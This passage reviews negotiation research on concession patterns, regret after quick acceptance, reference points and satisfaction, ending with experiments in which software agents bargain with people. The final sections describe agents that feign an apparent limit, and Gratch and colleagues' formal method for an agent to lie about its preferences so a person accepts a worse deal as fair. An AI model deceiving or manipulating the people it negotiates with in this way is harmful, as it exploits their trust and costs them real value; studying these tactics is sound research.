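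The pair talked for five minutes, and then the student rated ten proposals from 1 to 7 for attractiveness. Nine combined limited legalisation with something for its opponents, such as stiffer penalties for hard drugs. The experimenter picked a proposal that the student had rated 4, "somewhat attractive", and secretly signalled it to the assistant, who offered it. The assistant told 19 students that they were getting a different proposal from the one prepared beforehand, changed in light of what they had said, and told the other 20 that it was the one prepared beforehand.

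| | Assistant credited the student | Assistant gave no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Student felt they had influenced the proposal (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 3.25 |
| Student felt the proposal took their position into account (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.65 |
| Size of the concession, in the student's view (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 3.45 |
| Liking for the assistant (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 5.10 |
| Accepted the proposal | 63% | 40% |

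The differences in influence and liking were statistically significant. The difference in the size of the concession was not quite significant (p = .07), and the difference in whether the proposal took participants' position into account was far from significant. The two groups did not differ significantly in how attractive they found the proposal. A false claim about where the offer came from seems to have increased agreement without making the offer more attractive.

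The percentages make the evidence for that extra agreement look stronger than it is. They represent 12 of 19 students and 8 of 20, and a simple chi-square test gives a p-value of about .15. Ward and colleagues report .0075 after adjusting for how strongly students supported legalisation at the start. The adjustment is reasonable, because by chance the credited group contained more of the strongest supporters, who should have been harder to win over. But with only 39 people, a result that depends so heavily on an adjustment needs to be replicated.

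Ward and colleagues contrast their results with those of Benton and colleagues. They consider the assistant's offer a real concession in both conditions, because an opponent of legalisation was offering partial legalisation. Most students still refused unless the assistant also gave them credit. Ward and colleagues conclude that seeming to moderate one's position was not enough.

The two experiments may agree more than this suggests. The students who got no credit heard one moderate proposal, which the assistant had prepared in advance. They never saw the assistant move from an earlier demand, so the assistant resembled Benton's narrow-win opponent. The credited students heard that the assistant had dropped one proposal for another, which is both a visible concession and a compliment. Either could have made them more willing to accept.

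Ward and colleagues reply that students' liking for the assistant predicted whether they accepted, but their ratings of the concession's size did not. This is some evidence for the compliment as the explanation, but the students rated their liking after deciding. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a deal may have made students like the assistant more.

A stronger test would cross the two factors, telling some students that the assistant had changed the proposal because of their arguments and others that it had done so for an unrelated reason. Kwon and Weingart's comparison of skill with outside constraints comes closer to this, since the other party conceded in both cases.

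### Concessions that shrink

Negotiators can also mislead each other through the size of their successive concessions. *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies, with 2,311 participants, on concessions that get smaller each round. When a seller lowers the price by 100, then 60, then 30, the buyer expects little more from later offers, concludes that the seller is close to their reservation price, and makes less ambitious counteroffers.

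The inference is reasonable if the seller is close to their limit, but any seller can plan such a sequence. Suppose the car seller, who would accept 6,000, opens at 11,000 and makes three concessions.

| | Opening | After one concession | After two | After three | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 11,000 | 10,125 | 9,250 | 8,375 | The next offer will be 7,500 |
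| Halving steps | 11,000 | 9,500 | 8,750 | 8,375 | The seller will never go below 8,000 |

Both sellers now ask 8,375. A buyer who would pay up to 10,000 and trusts the halving pattern will think there was only 2,000 to divide and that accepting captures 1,625 of it, or 81%. The real surplus is 4,000, so the buyer's share is 41%. The seller has deliberately created this gap between the perceived and real shares, and such gaps let worse terms go unnoticed.

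INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*, a summary of the research, describes an experiment in which MBA students negotiated the rent of a flat advertised at $1,500 a month with a program playing the landlord. For some students, the program lowered the rent to $1,400, $1,300 and then $1,200. For others, it lowered the rent to $1,300, $1,225 and then $1,200. In reply to the same $1,200 offer, students who had seen equal steps offered $811 on average, and those who had seen shrinking steps offered $879.

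Another study used a second-hand laptop priced at $1,500 and varied how quickly the concessions shrank.

| Seller's concessions | Buyers' average final offer |
|---|---|
| Equal | $909 |
| Shrinking slowly | $957 |
| Shrinking at a moderate rate | $975 |
| One very large, then very small | $937 |

The researchers think that the pattern works only if buyers notice it, but that a huge first concession makes the original price look like a fluke and later concessions look manipulative. The effect was also larger when the concessions shrank over more rounds and when the seller openly claimed to be near the limit.

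These figures are offers, which matter only if they lead to different deals. Tey and colleagues report worse deals for the recipients in Study 2. They also had pairs of executive MBA students negotiate a signing bonus by email, one as the recruiter and the other as the candidate. Every recruiter opened at $20,000. Some then added $2,000, $750 and $250, while others raised the offer to $23,000 in one step. In their final counteroffer, candidates who had seen the shrinking steps asked for $23,650, while the others asked for $28,161.

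*What's the Best Way to Give Ground in a Negotiation?*, an article for managers, describes this as a saving of about $4,500 for the recruiter. But the two figures are what candidates asked for, and a candidate who asks for $28,161 will not necessarily get it. Also, one group saw three concessions and the other saw only one, so the second group had no pattern to read and may have expected another $3,000 to follow. The rent and laptop studies better test the effect of shrinking concessions because they kept the number of concessions the same.

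MacMurray and Lawler's results suggest a limit on the tactic. Their seller also conceded and then stopped, and at first got more from buyers. From the fifth round, however, the seller conceded again whenever the buyer did. This showed that the seller could have gone further when it first stopped, which may be why the advantage faded. To keep the advantage, a negotiator probably has to stick to the apparent limit and risk the other side walking away.

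Few people use shrinking concessions unprompted. When the researchers asked 150 experienced professionals to plan four rounds of offers as a seller, 40% chose equal reductions and only 6% chose shrinking ones. The most common reason for avoiding shrinking concessions was the belief that they would not work as well, which 31% gave. Another 23% had not thought of them. Most negotiators therefore rarely face this tactic, though a person or program that plans its offers in advance could use it every time.

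Recipients in Study 5 protected themselves against the effect simply by thinking of a target before they started. A target gives the buyer a standard that does not depend on the seller's offers. The researchers advise against using the tactic when market research makes limits easy to estimate, when the parties have an ongoing relationship, or when they could both gain by trading across several issues.

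Tey and colleagues' findings cover beliefs, offers and deals, but don't show whether the recipients were pleased. A buyer who thinks they have pushed a seller to the limit might be proud of the result. But buyers in MacMurray and Lawler's study considered a seller less reasonable after the seller stopped conceding, so the same buyer might be satisfied with the price and dislike the seller.

### What scripts leave out

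In ordinary negotiations, people concede more to some opponents than to others, perhaps because those opponents bargain hard or are pleasant to deal with. If people who receive more concessions are more satisfied, their own behaviour could explain both. Researchers can rule this out by scripting the opponent's early moves and assigning the scripts at random.

The drawback is that the concessions are not real. The programmed landlord had no flat and no reservation price, and Ward's assistant had no rival proposal to give up. Participants responded to the concessions anyway, which is good evidence that apparent concessions can work. The experiments don't show whether real concessions would have worked better, or whether people who have met both kinds can tell them apart.

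Scripts also remove most of the conversation. Mertes and colleagues criticise three earlier experiments on stingy concessions for reducing the negotiation to an exchange of numbers and for having only 16 to 24 participants in each condition. Benton's experiment had far more students, but they too could exchange only demands. In ordinary bargaining, people ask why the price has moved and judge whether the answer is believable. Kwon and Weingart's results suggest that such judgments affect satisfaction, so an unexplained concession may have a different effect from one the seller has to explain.

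The payoffs in experiments can make toughness look safer than it is. Mertes and colleagues note that some experiments reward participants for agreeing or strongly imply that they should, and that impasses are less common in the laboratory than we would expect outside it. In MacMurray and Lawler's experiment, a buyer who failed to agree would supposedly receive $1, the same as the worst possible deal paid. Buyers therefore had nothing to gain financially by walking away, even from a very tough seller. A car buyer who can go to another dealer has a much better alternative.

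## Experiments in which satisfaction and terms come apart

Besides the other side's concessions, satisfaction with a deal can depend on how quickly the other side agreed, what other people paid, or which number the negotiator had in mind. Researchers have varied each of these three factors while either holding the terms equal or recording them, and some participants were happier with deals that were no better or were worse.

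### An offer the other side accepts at once

Suppose the car buyer makes a first offer of 8,000 and the seller accepts immediately. The buyer pays the price they proposed but probably wishes they had offered less.

Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec (2002) studied this reaction with two written scenarios and a simulated negotiation. *Relief versus Regret* (Kray and Gelfand, 2009) describes one scenario, in which a shop owner asks a customer to make an offer on an Oriental rug and either accepts it at once or exchanges several offers first. The final price was the same in both versions, but people were less satisfied when the owner accepted at once. Novemsky and Schweitzer note that people whose offers were accepted immediately were less satisfied even when they had earned more surplus.

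The proposed cause is upward counterfactual thinking, imagining how events could have gone better. In the rug scenario, these thoughts statistically accounted for the link between how the negotiation went and how satisfied people were.

Kray and Gelfand repeated the test with 118 MBA students, who read about negotiating a salary for a job that typically paid around $95,000. In both versions, the negotiation ended at $100,000. In one, the employer accepted the candidate's first request immediately. In the other, both sides made concessions over 20 minutes. The students then listed up to three thoughts they would have after the meeting.

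| | Employer accepted at once | Both sides conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 3.14 | 4.37 |
| Regret at not asking for more (1 to 7) | 6.25 | 5.07 |
| Share of thoughts about how to have done better | 59% | 16% |

The difference in satisfaction is one standard deviation, which is large for two identical salaries. But the satisfaction score combined three questions, about the salary, having negotiated effectively, and relief that the negotiation was over. Someone who has bargained for 20 minutes has more reason to feel they negotiated effectively, so part of the difference may reflect how people felt about themselves rather than the salary.

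The candidates may have been right to be disappointed. An employer who agrees to $100,000 without hesitating would probably have paid more, while one who first refuses a higher figure may be closer to its limit. Two people on the same salary can therefore have different shares of the surplus, and an employer's quick agreement is evidence that the candidate's share is small.

A car seller who is delighted with an offer of 8,000 can hide their willingness to go lower by hesitating, asking for 9,500 and coming down to 8,000 in steps. The buyer then pays the same price as if the seller had accepted at once, but feels better about it. Too much reluctance may do harm, though. *Beyond the First Offer* (Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting, 2023) cites an experiment by Fassina and Whyte (2014) in which flinching at a first offer could improve the flincher's terms but made the relationship worse.

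### When a quick yes is a relief

Some people prefer not to bargain. In Kray and Gelfand's first experiment, 34 undergraduates read a similar scenario in which everyone got $50,000. Some asked for $50,000 and got it at once. The others asked for $54,000, received a counteroffer of $46,000, and settled at the midpoint. Women reported more relief after the immediate acceptance (5.33 out of 7) than after bargaining (4.00). Men reported less relief after the immediate acceptance (4.22 against 5.29), but that difference was not statistically significant.

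Kray and Gelfand's explanation is that women face greater social risks than men when they bargain, so a quick agreement spares them more risk. In a separate survey of 135 undergraduates, women rated the relationship with an employer as more important than winning or appearing competent (7.42 against 6.67 on a nine-point scale). Men rated the two about equally.

The MBA experiment also tested whether this depends on knowing that employers expect people to bargain. Half of the students read that employers use salary negotiations to judge new staff. Among the other half, men were much more satisfied after bargaining than after an immediate yes (4.86 against 3.08), while women were about equally satisfied with both (4.58 and 4.30). Women who had read about employers' use of negotiations were unhappy with an immediate yes (2.72).

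These comparisons involve only about ten women per group, and women preferred quick acceptance in one experiment but had no preference in the other. Kray and Gelfand suggest that the MBA students had learned through age and business experience that immediate acceptance is unusual. Whatever the role of gender, some people find haggling unpleasant, and a seller who prolongs it to make them feel successful may annoy them.

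### Aiming high and feeling worse

What negotiators focus on can also change how satisfied they are. Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002), in *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*, compared negotiators who focused on their target price, the best outcome they could hope for, with others who focused on a lower bound such as their reservation price. Those who focused on their targets got better deals but were less satisfied with them.

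In the last of three experiments in Galinsky, Mussweiler and Husted Medvec (2002), *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations*, the researchers reminded negotiators of their lower bound after the bargaining had ended but, according to the working-paper version, before they filled out the satisfaction measure. The reminder made those who had focused on their targets more satisfied, and satisfaction once again went with better outcomes. Since the deals were already made, the reminder must have changed what people compared them with. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to think about the target while bargaining and about the reservation price afterwards.

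Oesch and Galinsky, in *First offers in negotiations*, trace the gap between satisfaction and outcome to negotiators' own opening offers. People who focus on their targets open more ambitiously, which anchors the final price in their favour. But they also judge the result against their opening offer, so every step away from it can feel like a loss. In the car example, the seller in deal B earns 1,000 more than the seller in deal A but has also come down by 2,500, and might be less satisfied.

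Schaerer and colleagues' condominium experiment was a partial replication that borrowed the focus instructions but used a much simpler task. Sellers who focused on their target asked for $534,880 on average, about $25,000 more than those who focused on their reservation price, but they were less satisfied with the buyer's offer (3.30 against 4.74 out of 7). Measured in standard deviations, the difference in satisfaction (*d* = 1.12) was larger than the difference in the amount they asked for (*d* = 0.73).

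### Choosing what the other side compares

If thinking about their reservation price makes people ask for less and feel better, the other side has a reason to draw their attention to it. Schaerer and colleagues tested whether a buyer could do this with a single question. In one experiment, 306 online participants played condominium sellers with a reservation price of $320,000 and a target of $580,000. The buyer offered every seller $450,000, and asked some how the offer compared with the minimum they would accept and others how it compared with their target.

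| Buyer's question | Average counteroffer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Satisfaction with the offer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the seller's minimum | $470,200 | $433,900 | 5.37 |
| None | $506,778 | $466,515 | 4.91 |
| About the seller's target | $522,717 | $484,899 | 4.16 |

Only the sellers whom the buyer asked about their minimum gave an average lowest price below the $450,000 on offer. That single question lowered their stated limit by more than $30,000 compared with sellers who heard no question, and they liked the offer more. The effect also appeared among 190 people who negotiate and sell for a living. Those asked about their fallback offer made lower counteroffers than those asked about their target (£483,155 against £497,914) and were more satisfied (5.02 against 4.31).

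The tactic backfires when the other person has a good alternative. In another experiment, participants selling a restaurant chain received an offer of $7.5 million. When their best other offer was $4.5 million, asking about their minimum lowered their counteroffers from $9.04 million to $8.58 million and raised their satisfaction from 5.05 to 5.45. When their best other offer was $9.5 million, it raised their counteroffers from $9.82 million to $10.34 million and lowered their satisfaction from 2.04 to 1.54. This reversal is good evidence for the explanation, because the question directed people with the better alternative to a number well above the offer.

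Few negotiators ask about the minimum. Schaerer and colleagues found the question in only 4 cases among 304 MBA students who bargained freely. When asked to choose between the two questions, 69% of MBA students and 85% of undergraduates chose the one about the target. Most of the undergraduates gave reasons such as politeness, but the target question left the other side less satisfied.

### Other buyers and the seller's limit

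A negotiator can also compare a deal with what someone else paid, or with the price the other side would have accepted. Novemsky and Schweitzer found that these comparisons affect satisfaction very differently. They asked 265 people at a train station to imagine buying an old coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110. Some then learned what a friend had paid for a similar coin, and some learned the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

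| What the buyer learned | Satisfaction (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.68 |
| A friend paid $100 | 7.31 |
| A friend paid $60 | 4.41 |
| The seller would have taken $70 | 4.73 |
| The seller would have taken $30 | 3.10 |

News about a friend could raise or lower satisfaction, but news about the seller's limit only lowered it. Buyers who paid $80 and learned that the seller's limit was $70 had captured 75% of the surplus, an excellent result, but were somewhat less satisfied than buyers who learned nothing (the difference was not quite significant, at p = .083). Buyers who learned that the limit was $30 had captured 37.5%, the same share as in deal B, and were plainly unhappy. This suggests that the buyer in deal B would be much less pleased after learning that the seller would have taken 6,000.

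People may have disliked hearing that they had done better than the seller because they felt bad about an unequal split, or because they regretted the money they could have saved. Another experiment, with 155 students, supports regret. When students weren't told a friend's price, their satisfaction was 2.77 if the seller would have gone $30 lower and the split was equal, 5.36 if the seller would have gone $10 lower, and 6.04 if the seller had already reached their limit. A buyer who believes the seller can go no lower is almost as satisfied as possible, so sellers have a motive to create that belief, as the shrinking concessions studied by Tey and colleagues do.

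Sellers have even more freedom when they compare a buyer with other customers. As Novemsky and Schweitzer point out, a car dealer can search a long list of past sales for one in which the buyer paid more, and mention that one. People also make such comparisons unprompted. In the second truck exercise, where nobody had heard what others paid, buyers' beliefs about how they had done compared with other buyers explained about 23% of the variation in their satisfaction, while the price explained less than 1%. Buyers may believe they did well because they are satisfied, but comparisons also affect satisfaction, as Novemsky and Schweitzer showed in the first truck exercise, where the researchers chose the comparison.

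Independent information about an item's value can reduce the effect of comparisons with other buyers on satisfaction. In the last coin experiment, 202 airport passengers read that an expert had valued the coin at $120, that an expert had valued it at $45, or that the queue for the expert was too long. With no valuation, people were 2.63 points more satisfied if their friend had paid more than they had than if the friend had paid less. The difference fell to 1.61 points with the high valuation. With the low valuation, which meant they had overpaid, it fell to 0.41 points and was not significant.

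### Reference points and the pleasure of a bargain

In all these experiments, people seem to judge a price against a reference point, a number they have in mind as a standard. In 1985, the economist Richard Thaler used this idea to divide the value of a purchase into two parts. Acquisition utility depends on what the item is worth to the buyer compared with its price. Transaction utility is roughly the pleasure of getting a bargain, and depends on how the price compares with a reference price.

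Shops appeal to transaction utility when they print an old price beside the new one. *Strengthening the Influence of Advertised Reference Prices* (2020) gives the example of jeans that sell for $39.99 next to an advertised price of $119.99. The higher price can raise the shopper's idea of a normal price, which makes $39.99 look like a better deal. A seller's opening price could have a similar effect in a negotiation.

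To see what this would mean for the car, assume that the buyer treats the opening price as the reference point:

satisfaction = (10,000 − price) + λ(opening price − price)

The first part is the most the buyer would have paid minus the price they did pay. The second is the reduction they obtained, multiplied by λ, the weight they give to getting a bargain. A buyer with a λ of 0 cares only about the money. Deal C is a comparison case in which the seller asks 8,500 and never lowers the price.

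| | Money kept | Reduction | Satisfaction | If λ = 0.2 | If λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Deal B | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,500 + 2,500λ | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Deal C | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Deal B feels better than deal A when 1,500 + 2,500λ is greater than 2,500, which means λ must be above 0.4. It feels better than deal C whenever λ is above 0. A buyer who cares even slightly about bargains will therefore be more satisfied with B than with C, although the terms are equal, but must care considerably more to prefer B to A, which has the better price.

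The formula can also be used to calculate how much higher a seller must open to offset a higher price. Charging 100 more lowers the buyer's satisfaction by 100(1 + λ), and opening 100 higher raises it by 100λ. If λ is 0.4, a seller who opens 350 higher can charge 100 more and leave the buyer just as satisfied.

The value of λ here is only an illustration. Researchers could estimate λ by varying the opening and final prices separately and comparing their effects on satisfaction. λ would exceed 0.4 only if raising the opening price by 100 pleased buyers more than cutting the final price by about 29.

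Negotiators can judge a price against something other than the opening price. A buyer who compares it with the seller's limit can at best match that limit, because no seller willingly goes below it. This fits the coin results, in which learning the limit reduced satisfaction.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers who choose the reference point after seeing the results can explain almost anything. Some of Kray and Gelfand's candidates asked for $54,000 and bargained down to $50,000, while others asked for $50,000 and got it. If people judged a salary by their own request, the second group should have been happier. In the MBA version, the first group was happier, which makes sense only if they judged the salary by the employer's low counteroffer, or if the second group judged theirs by a higher salary they imagined they could have had. The reminder experiment and the restaurant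 experiment are more convincing because the researchers set the reference point themselves and then observed its effect.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula sets no upper limit on satisfaction. If the seller opened at 50,000 and came down to 8,500, a buyer with a λ of 0.4 would have a satisfaction of 18,100, more than seven times that of the buyer in deal A, although a real buyer would probably have left the negotiation.

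Offence also affects how satisfied negotiators feel. Petrowsky and colleagues found bad feeling after ambitious opening offers, and their tests gave little sign that selective publication explained the finding. The effect seemed stronger when the parties were negotiating over a single issue or otherwise had directly opposed interests (−0.49) than when they could gain from trade-offs or shared preferences (−0.16), but the difference was not statistically significant. Lipp and colleagues found that more aggressive counteroffers lowered subjective value for both the negotiator who made them and the one who received them. They also cite a study by Maaravi and colleagues (2014) in which people rated their own results as worse when the other side had used a strong anchor. Those ratings may have been accurate, because strong anchors tend to produce worse results for the side that receives them.

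None of this directly tests how the buyer in deal B feels at the end. In Petrowsky and colleagues' two experiments, participants rated the relationship right after hearing the opening offer. The scripted seller then rejected up to four counteroffers without conceding anything. The experiments therefore measured the offence that a high opening offer causes, but not whether later concessions make up for it.

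The formula also leaves out the effort of bargaining, which matters to people who are relieved when an offer is accepted quickly. It holds the car's value to the buyer fixed at 10,000, although Kwon and Weingart's scenarios suggest that a badly timed concession can make people think an item is worth less. Novemsky and Schweitzer checked for a related problem in the coin experiment by controlling for what people thought the coin was worth, and comparisons still affected satisfaction.

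Finally, the formula adds the two parts, which implies that a flattering comparison pleases the buyer equally whether or not the item is worth its price. The expert valuations suggest otherwise, since such a comparison hardly raised satisfaction among people who knew the coin was worth only $45. If car buyers are similar, staged concessions should work best on those who can't tell what the car is worth.

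### The evidence for each form of the gap

The strongest direct evidence is that people who get equal terms can differ in how satisfied they are. Several research teams have found such differences in experiments involving rugs, salaries, trucks and coins, and the effects are often large. Most of this evidence comes from written scenarios in which people predict how they would feel, but the truck exercise found the same kind of gap after people had actually bargained. The main reservation is that people who agree to the same price can get different shares of the surplus, so some may have had good reason to be dissatisfied.

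There is less evidence, though still a fair amount, that negotiators can be more satisfied with worse terms. The target-focus experiments support this best because they recorded both outcomes and satisfaction, but the researchers changed what the negotiators thought about, not what their opponents did. Schaerer and colleagues showed that an opponent can direct those thoughts, but they measured only counteroffers and stated limits. The people who were dissatisfied with an immediate yes despite earning more surplus are a closer match to deals A and B. So are the students who faced Benton's retreating opponent, although failed deals may explain those students' satisfaction.

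The evidence that worse terms go unnoticed is mostly indirect. The coin buyers were much less happy once they learned that the seller would have taken $30, so not knowing the seller's limit can keep a buyer happier. But the experiment does not show how often real buyers are in that position.

Recent preregistered studies have mostly examined how high people make their first offers. Support for the 2002 findings on immediate acceptance and target focus seems to come mainly from follow-ups that used different materials, such as salaries in Kray and Gelfand's study and a condominium in Schaerer's. Preregistration is also rare in related research on first offers. Of the 90 studies that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled, 84 had not registered their hypotheses in advance, and 366 of the 374 effects came from written scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises.

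A fairly simple experiment could test the opening example directly by randomly assigning buyers to a seller who asks 7,500 and stays there, or to one who opens at 11,000 and comes down to 8,500. Researchers would record who walked away, what the others paid, and how satisfied all the buyers were before and after learning that both sellers would have taken 6,000.

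## Experiments with software agents that bargain with people

A computer program could play the two sellers in that experiment well, because it can follow either script exactly, unaffected by fatigue or sympathy. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, make a similar case for using AI agents in negotiation research, because people interpret the same instructions differently and adjust their behaviour to the other side. Researchers have already paired people with bargaining software many times. Often they wanted to know which agents win, and they did not always ask the human negotiators how they felt about the result.

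### Whether a program's retreat counts as a concession

In some older laboratory experiments, such as MacMurray and Lawler's, the participants did not know they were bargaining with a program. A buyer who knows the seller is software may react differently to the same offers. A program that lowers its price by 500 has no money of its own to lose and may only be following a schedule, but the concession can still cost the person or company it represents that money.

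The rival explanations of the door-in-the-face effect make different predictions about bargaining with software. Contrast should work whether a person or a program makes the offers. Guilt and self-presentation should matter less with a program, since few people worry about what a program thinks of them. The effect of reciprocity is harder to predict, because people might feel they owe a concession to the program, to the company behind it, or to nobody.

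Vaccaro and Curhan call the evidence mixed on whether people bargain with AI agents as they do with each other. People do respond to some social signals from machines. In an experiment by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, described by Vahidov, Kersten and Yu in *Human-Agent Negotiations* (2017), people who knew they were negotiating with software conceded more to an agent that expressed anger than to one that expressed happiness. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), cite work in which an agent's smiles or warm manner made people more willing to bargain with it again and led them to see it as fairer, even though the economic outcome was the same.

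That last result resembles a difference in satisfaction between people who got equal terms, but it came from the agent's manner, so we can learn little from it about concessions. Researchers could test concessions directly by showing all participants the same sequence of offers and telling half of them that a person was making the offers. Vaccaro and Curhan propose this kind of comparison for warmth and dominance.

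### Agents that open high and come down

In 2018, Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World*, ran an experiment that comes close to the comparison between deals A and B. They randomly assigned people recruited online to one of four agents and gave each pair ten minutes to divide 20 items, which were worth different numbers of points to each side. Two of the agents started by demanding nearly everything and came down as the person kept pushing. The other two made consistently fair offers. One agent of each type was polite and the other was rude. (If someone told the rude, fair agent that its offer sucked, it answered "Well, so does your face!")

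| Agent's strategy | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Opened high and came down | 36.56 | 24.73 |
| Made fair offers throughout | 32.09 | 30.06 |

These averages cover the 225 people who passed the researchers' checks. Those who faced a retreating agent earned about 18% fewer points. The two sides' combined points were almost the same under both strategies (61.3 and 62.2), so nearly everything the agent gained came from the person. Rudeness had no significant effect on either side's points.

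The people could have done better by waiting. All four agents were programmed to make a last offer with 30 seconds left that slightly favoured the person, unless the two had already agreed on something better. As with the programmed sellers in older experiments, the agents' apparent limit was not their real one, and most people who settled early had no way of knowing this.

Mell and colleagues asked people, before and after the negotiation, which tactics they would let a software agent use on their behalf, but did not report how satisfied people were. After facing a retreating agent, people became more willing to authorise misrepresentation (from 3.63 to 4.09 on a seven-point scale), while after facing a fair agent, their answers hardly changed (from 3.96 to 3.84). None of the agents had lied. This is weak evidence against the idea that a machine's concessions create goodwill, since people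 who experienced the retreat as generosity might be expected to become gentler. But someone can be pleased with a hard-won deal and also want to copy the opponent's methods.

Vahidov, Kersten and Yu compared four patterns of concessions. Their agents sold mobile phone plans to university students, who had two days to bargain online and could leave without a deal. Half of the conditions covered five issues, such as price and data, and the other half covered ten. The researchers scored each side's result from 0 to 100.

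| Agent's concessions | Deals reached | Seller's score per deal | Buyer's score per deal | Seller's average, counting failures as 0 | Buyer's average, counting failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small until close to the deadline | 53.6% | 73.67 | 12.52 | 39.52 | 6.72 |
| Small at first, then generous | 66.1% | 50.45 | 23.73 | 33.34 | 15.68 |
| Large at first, then shrinking | 75.9% | 51.88 | 24.35 | 39.36 | 18.48 |
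| Large from the start | 87.0% | 46.74 | 38.06 | 40.60 | 33.10 |

The shrinking pattern resembles the one that Tey and colleagues studied. Compared with the most generous pattern, the seller got better terms in the deals that closed, but fewer deals closed. As a result, the seller's overall average was slightly lower, while the buyers' average fell by 44%.

That conclusion depends on who was left in the sample. Of the 754 students who took part, Vahidov and colleagues analysed only the 368 who made more than one offer, to exclude people who were not taking the task seriously. This would also have removed students who quickly accepted a good offer, and generous agents probably made more good offers. Students were assigned to groups at random, but the groups may not have been comparable after the exclusions.

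In an earlier experiment, Vahidov, Kersten and Saade (2014), in *An experimental study of software agent negotiations with humans*, had people negotiate over a computer with agents that used five different tactics. The agents did better than human negotiators overall. The experiment was one of the earlier ones with software agents to collect both subjective and objective measures.

### The misrepresentation game

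An agent can also make a concession look like a sacrifice by lying about what it wants. In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson worked out how a self-interested negotiator should use this tactic on a typical person, who is honest, cares about fairness and expects the other side to be honest too.

In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Every piece of fruit is worth $5 to him, while she values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both tell the truth, a fair division gives him the oranges and one apple and gives her two apples, so each receives fruit they value at $20. Suppose she instead says that she likes all the fruit equally.

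| | He gets | Worth to him | She gets | Worth to her, as he sees it | Real worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 3 oranges, 1 apple | $20 | 2 apples | $20 | $20 |
| She lies | 3 oranges | $15 | 3 apples | $15 | $30 |

He thinks they have split the basket evenly. Her lie also makes her seem to concede three oranges, though she never wanted them. Unlike the car seller's retreat from 11,000, this concession doesn't require a high opening price or even a second offer.

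Gratch and colleagues state the problem mathematically. Let *aᵢ* be how much the liar really values issue *i*, *āᵢ* how much the liar claims to value it, and *bᵢ* how much the other side values it. The two sides receive amounts *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* of each issue. The liar chooses the false values to maximise

Σ *aᵢxᵢ*, the liar's true gain,

but the division has to look efficient and fair to someone who believes the lie, which limits the liar's apparent gain:

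Σ *āᵢxᵢ* ≤ Σ *bᵢyᵢ*.

To keep the problem manageable, they assume that each side ranks the issues, so that five issues have values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. If there is the same amount of every issue, the best lie is to claim to have the same ranking as the other side, which they call the fixed-pie lie. It is easy to believe because people tend to assume from the start that the other side wants the same things they do.

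Suppose the two sides' real rankings of five divisible issues are exact opposites. An honest, fair split gives each side 10.5 points out of 15. With the fixed-pie lie, the liar gets 12.75 and the other side gets 7.5, which it thinks is half of everything there was to divide. Gratch and colleagues calculated the results for all 14,400 combinations of rankings and found that lying never does worse than honesty if the liar knows the other side's ranking.

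An agent that lies about its preferences without knowing the other person's ranking has to ask about it, and people expect something in return for an answer. The agent can ask whether someone prefers apples to oranges and then claim the same preference, but this is less reliable than lying when the ranking is already known. In a simulation where the two sides had opposed rankings, honesty did better after certain numbers of questions, because early lies limited what the agent could plausibly say later.

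To test the lie on people, the researchers had 75 online participants read a scripted conversation with an opponent about dividing fruit and imagine they were taking part. Everyone then saw the same offer, and only the opponent's statements about its own preferences differed.

| Opponent's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
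| False, matching the participant's preferences | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| None | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

The lie clearly increased acceptance and perceived fairness. The difference in satisfaction between the lying and honest opponents was fairly large but not quite statistically significant (p = .065), and trust was about the same in all three groups.

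The honest opponent made the same lopsided offer as the liar, so the experiment shows that people object to a bad share when they can see it. It doesn't show that they prefer liars to honest negotiators who offer a fair deal. The experiment is good evidence that people can fail to notice worse terms, although the negotiation was imaginary and nobody had anything at stake.

As a simple defence, Gratch and colleagues suggest proposing the reverse deal. The man could offer the woman all the oranges in exchange for all the apples. If she really liked them equally, she would not mind, so refusing would show that she did not. A car buyer has no equivalent test, because there is only one price to argue about.

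### An agent that traded favours

Repeated negotiations should make it harder to exploit people, because they can retaliate the next time. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest for negotiating software, tested this in the second year of its league against human opponents. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for ten submitted agents and a standard one for comparison. Each agent negotiated with about 25 people recruited online, three times with each person.

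After every negotiation, people rated how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked their opponent and how willing they were to negotiate with it again. Mell and colleagues added the three ratings into a likeability score, which averaged 14.4 out of 21 across all the agents. Glinda, the friendliest agent, scored highest at 17.7, and Quirinal scored lowest at 12.2.

The winning agent, Equalist, was designed to trade favours across negotiations. It offered people a very good deal in the first, asked for one in return in the second, and bargained hard in the third.

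| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalist's points | 24.5 | 36.1 | 29.1 | 89.7 |
| Average agent's points | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 77.0 |

Equalist's first-round favour left it only 0.3 points behind the average agent, and in the second round it finished 9.4 points ahead. This looks very much like people reciprocating a machine's favour and returning far more than they had received. Mell and colleagues suggest that people recognise when they owe a favour but lose track of its size, much as Pruitt and Drews's bargainers responded in the same way to large and small concessions. However, the scores don't show what Equalist would have earned with the same people without the earlier favour, and it may simply have bargained more skilfully.

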